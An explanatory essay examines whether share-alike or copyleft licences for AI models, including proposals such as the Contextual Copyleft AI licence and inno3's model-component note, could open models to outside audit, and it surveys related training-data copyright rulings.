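# Share-alike rules for AI models: would they improve transparency and outside oversight?

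## Copyleft, share-alike and outside oversight of AI

Copyleft is a way of licensing a program or creative work. The owner lets anyone use, change and share the work, on condition that anything they build from it and distribute carries the same terms. Copyleft comes from the free software movement, whose main copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes widely used licences for text, images and data, calls the same condition share-alike.

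Companies train AI models on enormous quantities of text, images and code, some of it under share-alike licences, and several leading developers publish little about the resulting models. Some researchers have therefore asked whether the share-alike condition could extend to the models themselves. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024) describes one version, a tailor-made licence that would permit training if the developer made the trained model available on share-alike terms. The two copyright scholars were concerned about free-riding on shared resources, but such a licence would also require developers to disclose things they now keep private, so it could also open AI development to outside checks.

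### How copyleft works

Copyright law gives the author of a work exclusive rights, chiefly to copy, adapt and distribute it. Anyone else needs permission to do those things, either from the author through a licence or from the law through an exception such as fair use in the United States or the text-and-data-mining exceptions in the European Union. Copying without either kind of permission is infringement.

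Copyleft depends on that default. The author gives everyone a broad permission with a condition attached. Szkalej and Senftleben explain that anyone who ignores the condition is acting outside the permission and so infringes copyright. This is also why a copyleft author keeps the copyright. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, if a programmer puts a program in the public domain, a middleman can alter it and sell the result as a closed product, and buyers lose the freedom the programmer meant them to have.

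The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) lets anyone run a program or change it privately without conditions. Its obligations begin when someone "conveys" the program, which means enabling others to make or receive a copy. Anyone who conveys it in executable form (the form a computer runs and a person can hardly read) must also supply its Corresponding Source, which is all the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify it, including the scripts that control those steps. Anyone who conveys a modified version must license the whole of it under the GPL. The source has to be provided only to people who have a copy of the program, though any of them may then publish it. A company that only lets people use the program over a network does not convey a copy, so it does not have to supply the source. A variant of the licence, the Affero GPL (AGPL),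 addresses this gap.

The computer company NeXT ran into this condition when it built a compiler for the Objective-C language. A compiler translates source code into a form that computers can run. NeXT added its own component to GCC, the GNU Project's compiler, which is under the GPL. It hoped to keep the component closed by shipping it as separate precompiled files that users would join to GCC themselves. Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project, recounts in the essay *Copyleft* that a lawyer for the project judged that this would not get round the licence. NeXT released the component's source code.

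The share-alike condition requires less than the GPL. Suppose a teacher translates a beekeeping guide published under Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International* licence and posts the translation online. The licence treats the translation as adapted material, so the teacher must credit the original and put the translation under the same licence, a later version of it, or one that Creative Commons has approved as equivalent. These duties apply only if the teacher shares the translation, and they don't include handing over drafts or a glossary. The licence has no counterpart to the GPL's source-code duty. This matters a good deal for AI models, because the licence would not require a developer to release training data or code even if the model counted as an adaptation.

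A breach of either licence automatically ends the user's permission. Creative Commons restores it if the user fixes the problem within 30 days of discovering it. The GPL restores it permanently if a first-time offender fixes the problem within 30 days of receiving the copyright holder's notice.

### The parts of an AI model

Ordinary software divides fairly clearly into source code and finished program. An AI model has more parts, and people use the word "model" for different selections of them. The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers of computation it has and how they connect. The weights are learned numbers that, together with the architecture, determine how the model responds to an input. The developer derives the weights from training data using training code. Inference code runs the finished model. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition*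 counts the architecture, weights and inference code as the model, and treats the training code and information about the data as the means of producing it.

The parts of an AI model differ greatly in how much they reveal about its behaviour. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes inference code as a thin and relatively simple layer that competitors can generally do without. It is the part most like a conventional program, and copyright probably protects it, but it contains almost nothing about how the model came to behave as it does. The weights encode the model's behaviour, but nobody can simply read them. In that respect they resemble an executable program, although developers modify weights directly by training them further, whereas programmers seldom edit an executable. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no agreement on whether,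 or under what conditions, standard open-source licences can govern weights.

A chatbot's customers use a deployed service built around the model. The service includes filters on inputs and outputs, standing instructions from the company, connections to tools such as web search, and a good deal of ordinary software. The company can change any of this from one day to the next without changing the model's weights. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, therefore comes without the developer's service, and often without the model's training data and code.

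### What "public data" covers

Developers often say they train on public data, meaning material that anyone can access online. The phrase covers works with very different legal statuses.

Some of the material is in the public domain, usually because the copyright has expired, so nobody can attach a condition to it. The French start-up Pleias coordinated a training set of such material, Common Corpus. Open Future, a think tank that works on the digital commons, describes it in *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning* as consisting entirely of public-domain texts. The think tank also points out the drawback that old texts leave out most contemporary information.

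Some works carry a permissive licence, such as Creative Commons Attribution or the Apache and BSD software licences. These require people to give credit and keep notices, but let them build closed products. Share-alike licences, such as Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike, the GPL and the AGPL, also require people to pass on the same terms when they share the work or adapted versions of it.

Much other material is publicly visible but carries no public licence. A newspaper article, a personal blog or a photograph on a shop's website normally remains under full copyright. A public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub is also still under copyright if its owner has attached no licence, as *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021) notes, even though programmers often associate such sites with sharing. Training sets mix all of this together. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages,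 is a primary source for the datasets that OpenAI and others use, according to the legal researcher Chandrasekhar in *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*.

A licence can bind only people who use the licensed work, and only where their use needs permission. The author of a GPL program can set terms for that program, but not for a newspaper article in the same training set. If a copyright exception covers training on the article, the developer owes the newspaper nothing. Otherwise the newspaper can sue for infringement, but it cannot enforce a condition requiring release of the model, because it never offered a licence with that condition. Even share-alike authors cannot enforce their terms where an exception applies, because the Creative Commons licence expressly frees the user from its terms in that case.

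A duty to release models trained on any public data at all would need a statute, because licences could not create it. Legislators can require disclosure without relying on licences. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires technical documentation and summaries of training data for general-purpose models. A statutory share-alike rule would go much further, and its supporters would have to justify it to legislators on grounds other than an author's right to set terms.

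### Transparency, oversight and access

Transparency means that a developer publishes information. Oversight means that someone outside the developer can check the model or the developer's conduct and act on the findings by getting a fault fixed, delaying a release or imposing a penalty. Either can exist without the other. A company may publish weights that no competent person ever examines. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested unreleased models and found safety problems, which the developers addressed before release without having to publish the weights.

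Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite those tests in arguing that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems. They argue that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take experts to interpret. They want independent auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information about the whole company as well as its models, including how it protects its weights from theft, which systems it uses only internally, and how it makes decisions about safety. Their framework is mostly about models with private weights, and they say that only part of it applies to open-weight models. They are therefore proposing a different remedy from share-alike, and they leave open how much an auditor could do with a model that a share-alike rule had forced a developer to release.

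How much an external auditor can find out depends first on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish the following kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access | What the auditor has | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Test questions; attempts to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word of the output | Attacks guided by those signals |
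| De facto white-box | Can run any analysis on the model through an interface, without being able to copy the weights | Further training to bring out dormant abilities; study of internal mechanisms; much stronger automated attacks |
| White-box | Full access to the weights and internal activity | All of the above, on the auditor's own copy |
| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, source code, documentation, deployment details or the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to the data or method behind it |

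Authors define white-box access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in AI auditing, includes the training procedure and source code, while Casper and colleagues classify these as outside the box. The 2024 paper also argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because the outputs are direct evidence about the particular system being audited. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that querying is useful, but they object that it misses too much. There are far too many possible inputs to try, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

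Auditors need access to a model, information about it and time to work on it, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Outside evaluators are often short of information and time. The research organisation Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Publishing the weights would remove that time limit, since auditors could keep a copy for as long as they liked. But it would not let them examine the model before release, when a finding can still stop the release.

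### The steps between a licence and an audit

A share-alike rule would help an external auditor only if it met all six of the following conditions. Because the conditions depend on one another, a rule that met only five would give the auditor little or nothing.

1. Something useful is owed. A duty that covered only the inference code would leave an auditor about where they started, whereas weights, data and training code each open up a different kind of check.
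2. The duty attaches. Training on the work, or sharing the model afterwards, has to be an act for which the developer needed the author's permission. Otherwise the condition never comes into play.
3. Someone can enforce it. That takes a legal right to bring the claim, and also money and a reason to bother. Chandrasekhar observes that even tracking violations is a heavy burden for individual creators.
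4. Breaches are detectable. A developer that keeps its training data secret is also keeping the evidence that it used share-alike material.
5. Avoidance is costly. If a developer can cheaply filter out the share-alike material or find a substitute for it, the rule will mostly change what goes into training sets and release very little.
6. The release can be used. NeXT's case is a warning here. According to InformIT's *The Failure of the GPL*, the company had to publish its compiler code but not the runtime library, the larger and more complex piece of software that Objective-C programs needed in order to run. The GNU Project had to write a runtime library of its own before the released code was any good to it.

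## What a share-alike rule would make a developer release

How much a share-alike rule would make public depends on which act triggers the duty and what the developer then owes. Proposals from researchers and lawyers differ on both points. Some attach the condition to training material, so that a company that trains on the material owes something to the public. Others attach it to a finished model, or to a program that contains one, and so bind only people who build on that model or distribute that program. The choice matters a lot for outside oversight because the companies that disclose least mostly train their own models from scratch, and a licence on somebody else's model would not bind them.

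### Conditions attached to training material

The most direct proposal comes from Yale University's Digital Ethics Center. *The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a preprint in July 2025, proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI licence (CCAI), which adds a rule about training to the usual copyleft terms. According to Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*, a generative model trained on code under the licence counts as a derived work, and its developer must publish the model's architecture and training data.

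Suppose a volunteer releases a small library for reading weather-station files under CCAI, and a company's crawler collects it along with a hundred million other files. The company's duty to disclose covers the whole training set and the whole architecture, not just the part involving the library. The weights would presumably come under the licence too, since the whole model is the derived work. Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* ties the duty to training and doesn't mention distribution as a condition, so a company that offers its model only as an online service would apparently have to disclose the same things.

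The paper assesses the licence in three parts. The first finds that current copyright law could support it if training is not fair use, a question on which American courts have gone both ways (Hollich 2026, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*). The second compares the policy case for copyleft in ordinary software with the case in AI. It argues that the licence would give programmers more control over how AI companies use their code, encourage open models, and curb open-washing, the practice of marketing a system as open while keeping important components closed. The third weighs benefits against risks in both settings. Because people can misuse an open model directly, for instance to produce deceptive content, the paper calls complementary regulation essential and concludes that the licence is viable under robust regulation.

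That last condition weakens the case for using the licence as a tool of oversight. A government able to police the misuse of open models could probably also order developers to disclose architecture and training data, without waiting for a programmer's copyright claim. CCAI would add most where regulators are weak, but its authors' conclusion does not support it there.

inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses*, from a French consultancy on open-source licensing, contains a different objection. CCAI could reach beyond the software that its author licensed, and the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's test for software licences, does not let a licence impose terms on independent works. CCAI's premise answers part of this, because a model that derives from the code is not independent of it. But the same training set may contain a newspaper archive that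 the company paid for and records of its own customers. Nobody derived those from the volunteer's library, and a duty to publish the training data would cover them all the same.

Szkalej and Senftleben, with European law in mind, offer the Creative Commons community two choices. It could adopt the tailor-made licence they describe, or it could let copyright exceptions prevail, so that developers who train on share-alike works have no obligations in return. The licence's duties could cover curated datasets as well as the trained model. They could also cover what the model generates, through a chain of contracts that require each provider to put share-alike terms on the output. The community could adopt only the duties on models or only those on output.

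Only share-alike duties on models and datasets would help oversight much. Outsiders would learn nothing about the model from a share-alike licence on a logo that a customer generated. A duty to share the trained model would presumably require the developer to release the weights, so outsiders could run the model at once, but they would have to infer how the developer made it. CCAI has nearly the opposite emphasis, on architecture and training data. These describe how a model was made, but outsiders wouldn't have a working copy until somebody paid to train it again.

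### Conditions attached to a model or a program

Some developers who publish a model want other people's improvements to stay open, and many of them choose a software licence out of habit. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!*, argue that the GPL is poorly suited to this. Its terms describe copying, linking and modifying code, but not fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), merging two models or distillation, so an owner cannot be sure which of these produces a work that the licence covers. And because the GPL does not cover online services, a company can improve a GPL-licensed model and sell access to the closed result without breaking the licence.

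Duan and colleagues scored how clearly licences apply to models, giving up to one point each for stating their scope, granting copyright and patent rights, covering machine-learning activities and covering remote access. GPL version 3 got 2.5 out of 4, the AGPL 3.5 and Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 2.5. The licences that Duan and colleagues had drafted with a law firm got 4, which is unsurprising because they also chose the criteria. The breakdown is more informative than the totals, because it shows that the GPL got nothing for remote access and half a point for machine-learning activities.

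They also ran a test with software that encodes licence terms as logical rules and applies them to a description of how a model was built. In the test case, a company combined two real language models, PhoBERT under the AGPL and CKIP-Transformers under the GPL, and sold access to the combination. The software reported a duty to disclose source code for both. When the company instead put PhoBERT online unmodified, the duty disappeared, because the AGPL's network clause applies only to people who modify the program. Selling text generated by the combined model carried no duty either. The researchers then substituted a model under MG-BY-OS, one of their own licences ("OS" stands for open source), and the duty to disclose returned even though the company had only put the model online.

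The software was set to treat weights as source code, a generous assumption, and Duan and colleagues say it would report fewer problems without that setting. The test therefore shows what the licences would require if a court accepted that reading, which none has yet done.

MG-BY-OS is one of nine preset licences that the group built from five options, in the style of Creative Commons. All nine depend on somebody first choosing to publish a model. They could keep a long line of fine-tuned versions open, which would help anyone trying to trace a fault from one version to the next. They place no obligation on a company that trains its own model on public data.

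The open-source community has been slow to accept licences written for models. In February 2025, Duan (2025) told an Open Source Initiative mailing list, in *Pre-Advice for ModelGo Licenses Review*, that no licence for models yet met the Open Source Definition, although the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted 1.4 million models. A few months later, in the thread *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, a reviewer objected to a term that made permission depend on how people use the model, and saw no adequate justification for it. Any rule that covers hosted models has to attach a duty to running them, so its drafters can expect similar resistance, although the Open Source Initiative did approve the AGPL.

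The note from inno3 covers models inside open-source programs. A photo editor under the GPL might include a neural network that removes unwanted objects from pictures. According to inno3, people who distribute such programs currently stop at conventional source files, so the network arrives as a file of weights that nobody can trace to its origins. The note, which reached version 1.1 in draft in June 2026, is a statement that the program's copyright holders attach to their existing licence. It declares that they read the duty to supply source as covering the network too. Whoever distributes the editor would then owe:

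- the network's architecture, in a documented format that a computer can read;
- its weights;
- all the code for preparing data and for training, fine-tuning and evaluating the network;
- the training settings, including random seeds where these help to repeat the run;
- the training data if the distributor may lawfully pass it on, and otherwise a list of where to get it or a description good enough for a skilled person to assemble an equivalent set;
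- instructions for retraining or replacing the network and putting it back into the program.

This list is far more specific than the release terms of the other proposals, but the duty covers only a network that the program needs in order to work as intended. A network that merely comes on the same disk is exempt, and so is a model that the program calls over the internet. A distributor who builds in someone else's pre-trained model only has to identify it precisely and document any steps of their own. The large models behind commercial chatbots would rarely be covered.

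The note's legal force is uncertain too. inno3 concedes that a judge could reject the copyright holders' reading, but argues that publishing it in advance makes the opposite reading harder to defend. Its main precedent is the note Linus Torvalds attached to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Torvalds stated that programs which call on the kernel in the normal way are not derived works, and companies have relied on this for some thirty years without any court ruling on it. But Torvalds was narrowing the licence's reach, so companies had no reason to object. inno3's note would require distributors to hand over more than they do now, so some would have reason to fight it. The consultancy plans to begin with Hermine, a licence-compliance tool it helps to maintain, which does not yet contain a model.

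The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | What the developer releases | To whom | Whether hosted use counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAI (Shanklin and colleagues) | Training a generative model on code under the licence | Architecture and training data | The public | Apparently yes, since the duty follows from training |
| Tailor-made licence (Szkalej and Senftleben) | Training on works under the licence | The trained model; optionally curated datasets and share-alike terms on output | Anyone, on share-alike terms | It could, since release is the price of permission to train |
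| AI Model Component Note (inno3) | Distributing a copyleft program with a model built in | Weights, architecture, training code and settings, instructions, and data or a description of it | Whoever is entitled to the program's source code | Only where the program's own licence covers it, as the AGPL does for modified programs |
| MG-BY-OS (Duan and colleagues) | Publishing a model under the licence, or one built on it | Source files of the published model | Not only people who hold a copy | Yes |

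### What counts as a model's source

All of these proposals depend on an idea found in the GPL, which defines a work's source code as the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it. This definition is easy to apply to ordinary software, because a programmer who wants to change a program would nearly always rather have the human-written code than the compiled machine code. For models, people disagree about which part is the preferred form.

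There is a good argument that a model's weights count as its source code, which the GPL defines as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. Developers modify weights directly, and this costs very little compared with training from scratch. The Fair AI Public License 1.0, a share-alike licence whose text ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, uses the GPL's phrase and adds that source code includes models but excludes the datasets used to train them. Duan and colleagues' software likewise groups weights with source code and text, and classes only compiled programs as binaries.

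inno3 takes the contrary view that weights are the model's object code, its counterpart to the compiled program, and that the data and training scripts are its source. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) similarly describes open weights as a finished artefact without the blueprint. Besides the data itself, the missing parts often include the decisions about what went into it, the procedures for training on human feedback and the details of the computing set-up. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) gives a third answer. It classes a model's parameters as data, which would make open-data licences more suitable for them than open-source ones, and it limits open-source licences to the code that defines the architecture.

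The form a person prefers depends on the change they want to make, and much of this disagreement comes from assuming that there is one preferred form. A hospital that wants a chatbot to understand its abbreviations needs the weights and a few thousand examples. A developer who discovers private medical records in the training set, and wants a model that never saw them, needs the data and the training code, because further training cannot give that assurance. An auditor has some questions that the weights can answer and others that require the data and code. A rule that required only the weights would satisfy the definition for most people who adapt models, but would leave out what an auditor needs to trace a fault to its origin.

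inno3's draft has a sensible way of dealing with this. It looks at the forms that the distributor itself uses or holds, and requires those without degradation. A laboratory that retrains its model from a cleaned dataset every few months plainly works from the dataset and the code, so it would owe them as well as the weights. A small firm that fine-tuned a downloaded model would owe its own examples and scripts but could not owe a dataset it never had. The weak point is that outsiders seldom know what a developer holds.

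Training code is the easiest part to classify because it is software, the developer usually wrote it and can lawfully publish it, and it corresponds closely to the build scripts that the GPL already covers. The same is true of the settings for a training run. But no one can regenerate a model from code and settings without the data, which developers often have no right to publish.

### The compromise over training data

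The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, is a voluntary standard for what a developer must release to call a system open source. It requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. For data, it requires only "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data. The developer must describe all the training data, including the parts that nobody may share, and say where others can obtain the rest.

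The reason is largely legal. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that many training sets contain personal information or copyrighted works, and that the exceptions that let a developer copy web pages for text and data mining do not let it redistribute them. Chandrasekhar also says complete openness may be unfeasible or unlawful for datasets from web crawls. A definition that required release of the data would have excluded nearly every capable language model, including those from developers willing to publish everything they lawfully could.

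Free-software advocates dispute the compromise. According to inno3, the Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning application is free only if its training code and training data are free. According to Hatta, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, holds that data information falls short of the preferred form for modification. Nobody can repeat the process that produced a model using a dataset that is only substantially equivalent to the original. Some members of Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a free operating system, think most models that satisfy the definition could not go into Debian, because nobody may redistribute the training data as source. *MusGO* (2025), a study of openness in music-generating models, notes that some critics regard the missing data as a kind of open-washing.

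A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, tested an earlier draft of the definition with a small model that had memorised version 1.0 of the Linux kernel. The kernel is under the GPL, but the poster released the model under the permissive MIT licence. The model complied with the draft, which had rules about what a developer must disclose but none requiring the model's licence to respect the licences of the works inside it. A share-alike rule that borrowed the definition's list of components would need a separate clause covering the developer's obligations to the people whose work went into the model.

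Others on the forum looked for a way to keep the duty in force when somebody rebuilds the system on different data. In *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, one participant called this an "upstream copyleft" clause and found it interesting, but doubted that traditional copyleft could support it, citing Szkalej and Senftleben's study. Another replied that the proposal applied the principles of software freedom in a new domain, and that the AGPL had also appeared years after the original Open Source Definition. The AGPL shows that drafters can extend copyleft to new uses of a work, but it does not help with data that belongs to somebody else.

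A strict duty to release training data could even reduce what developers release. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) considers what would follow if strong copyleft terms applied in full to a model trained on copyleft material. The developer would arguably have to license the model, the training code and any new training data under compatible copyleft terms, but might have no right to do this with some of the data. The GPL bars anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations from conveying the work at all. Under the GPL, then, a developer with a mixed web dataset could not lawfully publish the weights. It could still run the model as an online service without releasing the data or the weights, because that is not conveying.

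Conflicts between copyleft licences can have a similar effect. A training set might contain works under two licences that each require the whole derived work to carry their own terms. Duan and colleagues' software picks one of the licences and reports an error, but software can't resolve the conflict. The developer would need new permission from one set of authors, or would have to remove their works and retrain the model.

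A flexible data clause like inno3's avoids most of this by having the developer provide what it lawfully can and document what is missing and why. This may be an acceptable compromise for oversight, since an auditor who knows that a model was trained on a particular medical database can ask its owner for access. But the developer writes the description, and an outsider who has nothing else cannot easily tell whether it is complete. The European Union's AI Act currently does little to encourage such documentation. Its exemption from some documentation duties for open-source models depends on public weights, architecture and usage information, and *MusGO* notes that the exemption does not explicitly mention training data.

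### Reproducible builds in place of source disclosure

Hatta argues that this debate focuses on the wrong thing. Copyleft worked because source code had a fixed relation to the running program, so anyone with the source could derive the program and check it. A trained model depends on the training settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the type of hardware, as well as on its code and data. Someone who receives the weights, the code or the dataset alone cannot reconstruct the model, or even check whether the published weights came from the published procedure.

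Hatta therefore proposes replacing share-alike terms with reproducible builds. In software, a build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical program, bit for bit. Free-software projects developed the practice to catch tampering, because a compromised machine can compile clean source code into a malicious program. For AI, this would require a complete list of inputs, including the exact training data, and a training process that gives the same result each time. The developer would fix or disclose the hardware and software, and independent bodies would repeat the process and publish their results. Systems able to improve themselves would also have to keep a signed log of every change and stay reproducible after each one. Hatta describes that last requirement as an open research problem.

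The evidence that any of this is feasible comes from both running and training models. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, found in September 2025 that a model gives varying answers to the same question mainly because the server processes questions in batches of varying size. After the company corrected for this, an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. Engineers on SGLang, a program for serving language models, later reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the method to one stage of training, reinforcement learning. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues reproduced the training of seven deep-learning models exactly. These results show that randomness is an engineering problem, but nobody repeated the full training of a frontier model in this work. Hatta accepts that at 2026 prices it would make no sense to require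 this of most developers for a trillion-parameter model, and suggests starting with small specialised models and letting checkers rebuild only samples of a larger training run.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. Hatta himself says that the free-software community has worked on reproducible builds for a little over a decade, and that projects such as Debian needed substantial effort to achieve them. The first GPL dates from 1989, so for more than twenty years people got what they wanted from copyleft by compiling source into programs that worked the same way but did not match bit for bit. Share-alike terms for models could also be useful without exact rebuilding, at least to people who want to adapt a model. Exact rebuilding matters more to an auditor, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in rare behaviours, and because an exact match is strong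 evidence that the developer's account of the training is true.

Reproducibility does not solve the data problem either. Hatta considers data information insufficient because an equivalent dataset will not yield identical weights. The checker therefore needs the exact training set, which the developer is often not allowed to publish. An independent body could receive the data in confidence, rebuild all or part of the model, and publish only the result. But someone would still have to oblige the developer to hand over the data, which a technical standard cannot do.

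## When the duty would attach to a trained model

Because a licence binds only people whose use of the work needs permission, an author who wants to apply share-alike to a trained model has to establish that:

1. training copies the licensed work in a way that copyright controls;
2. no copyright exception allows that copying;
3. the model, or whatever else the developer shares, contains the work or is a derived work.

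If all of this holds, the developer must release what it shares on the work's own terms.

The GPL and Creative Commons' share-alike licence attach their duties only to sharing, so a developer can train on works under these licences even if no copyright exception applies. The author has a claim only if what the developer later shares, such as the model, is a copy of the work or derived from it. Newer proposals such as the Contextual Copyleft AI licence attach the condition to training instead. An author using such a licence would still have to show that training needed permission, but not that copyright law treats the model as a derived work.

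Courts in three countries have ruled on parts of this argument. Only Doe v. GitHub involved openly licensed works.

| Case | Court and date | Holding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US District Court, Northern District of California, 23 June 2025 | Training on books was fair use; keeping a library of pirated books was not | Settlement of $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Same court, 25 June 2025 | Training was fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market | A claim about distributing pirated books remained |
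| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November 2025 | Song lyrics memorised by a model are copies inside it | Open to appeal when issued |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court of England and Wales, 4 November 2025 | A model that stores no copies of the training images is not an infringing copy | Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025 |
| GEMA v. Suno | Munich Regional Court I, 2026 | Memorised songs are copies inside the model, and the training infringed too | Appeal period still running on 7 September 2026 |
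| Doe v. GitHub | US Court of Appeals, Ninth Circuit, 16 September 2026 | A coding assistant's output does not "remove" copyright notices from the original code | Two contract claims were not part of the appeal |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US Court of Appeals, Third Circuit, 29 September 2026 | Copying legal summaries to train a competing search engine was not fair use | Upheld a partial judgment; the case was not over |

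### Whether training copies the work

Copying is the easiest point to establish. Szkalej and Senftleben divide development into five stages: collecting the material, converting it to a usable format, labelling it, training, and fixing the result as a finished model. European Union law gives authors control over temporary as well as permanent copies, even those in a computer's working memory. Szkalej and Senftleben therefore expect the first four stages to involve copying that needs either permission or an exception, but they doubt that the finished model involves such copying.

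Other countries could take a narrower view. Szkalej and Senftleben argue that the international treaties do not require states to give authors control over the copying involved in machine learning. Copyright is also territorial, so the law of the place where a company copies a work normally governs that copying. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its British claim over training because it could not show that Stability AI had trained its image generator in Britain.

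### The European exceptions for text and data mining

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and contracts cannot override it. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. Reservations for online material should be machine-readable. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work.

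These exceptions make the Creative Commons licence's terms inapplicable, and they also affect whether training produces adapted material, which the licence defines as a work modified "in a manner requiring permission". Szkalej and Senftleben reason that if Article 4 covers all the copying in training, nothing in the process requires permission, so it produces no adapted material. On this reading, a Wikipedia editor who takes no further step has no share-alike claim over training in the EU.

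The editor could reserve the right to mine the work. The exception in Article 4 would then no longer apply, and a commercial developer would need a licence. Creative Commons has always wanted its licences to leave exceptions intact, and this would use a licence to remove one. Szkalej and Senftleben see no inconsistency, because the directive itself makes the exception depend on the author's choice. Reserving the right could be difficult in practice because volunteers own the copyright in what they write for Wikipedia, but the site's operator controls the machine-readable signals that crawlers look for. Programmers who publish on GitHub are in much the same position.

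The form of the reservation can matter. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of image links and captions, for copying one of his photographs while building a dataset. The picture agency's website had a notice in ordinary prose prohibiting automated copying. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for LAION in December 2025, and did not accept that the notice was machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy.

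Even a valid reservation only puts the author in a position to bargain. Szkalej and Senftleben say that if the finished model contains nothing of the work, an author who wants the model released must rely on a contract made when the developer took the work for training. That contract binds only a developer who accepted it. A developer who copied the work without accepting the terms might have infringed copyright, but the author could sue only over the copying, because the developer never promised to publish the model.

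The condition applies more readily to datasets. The mining exceptions cover copying but not publication, so someone who publishes a curated dataset containing share-alike articles has to pass on the share-alike terms. Szkalej and Senftleben add that if the publisher doesn't, anyone who trains on the dataset arguably lacks the lawful access that the exceptions require. The model's developer could then lose its defence because of the publisher's mistake. But this helps only when someone publishes the dataset, which the most secretive developers don't do.

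### Fair use in the United States

American courts decide fair use case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A use is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

In Bartz, Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models "exceedingly transformative". He also accepted the scanning of print books that Anthropic had bought, but not its permanent library of books from pirate sites. The $1.5 billion settlement therefore concerned the piracy, not the training, and did not require Anthropic to publish a model. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

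Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in Kadrey, but on much narrower grounds. Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with those it was trained on. Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued had not produced meaningful evidence of this. The reasoning could be hard to apply to some share-alike projects. Wikipedia sells nothing, so it loses visits and future volunteers rather than sales when a chatbot answers its readers' questions. It is unclear whether a court would count that as harm to a market.

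Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, which publishes short summaries of points of law, called headnotes, above court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, using thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable juror could think otherwise, and he rejected Ross's fair use defence. The appeal court agreed, in what Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes as the first ruling of its kind by an American appeals court.

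Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) treats the dispute as an ordinary copyright case about a direct competitor using the material for a highly similar purpose. Ross's system returned passages from existing court opinions and did not generate text, which limits the ruling's reach. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, still argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that developers of generative models should take the ruling seriously.

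For copyleft authors, the important disagreement is over licence fees. Mills reads the appeal ruling as denying fair use where a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost training-licence fees as harm, since an author is entitled to those fees only if training needs permission. If the Third Circuit's approach spreads, the strongest claims may come from companies that offer a program under the GPL and also sell a commercial licence to customers who want to avoid the GPL's terms, because these companies can point to a price. A volunteer who has only offered the GPL would have to argue that releasing source code is itself a kind of payment.

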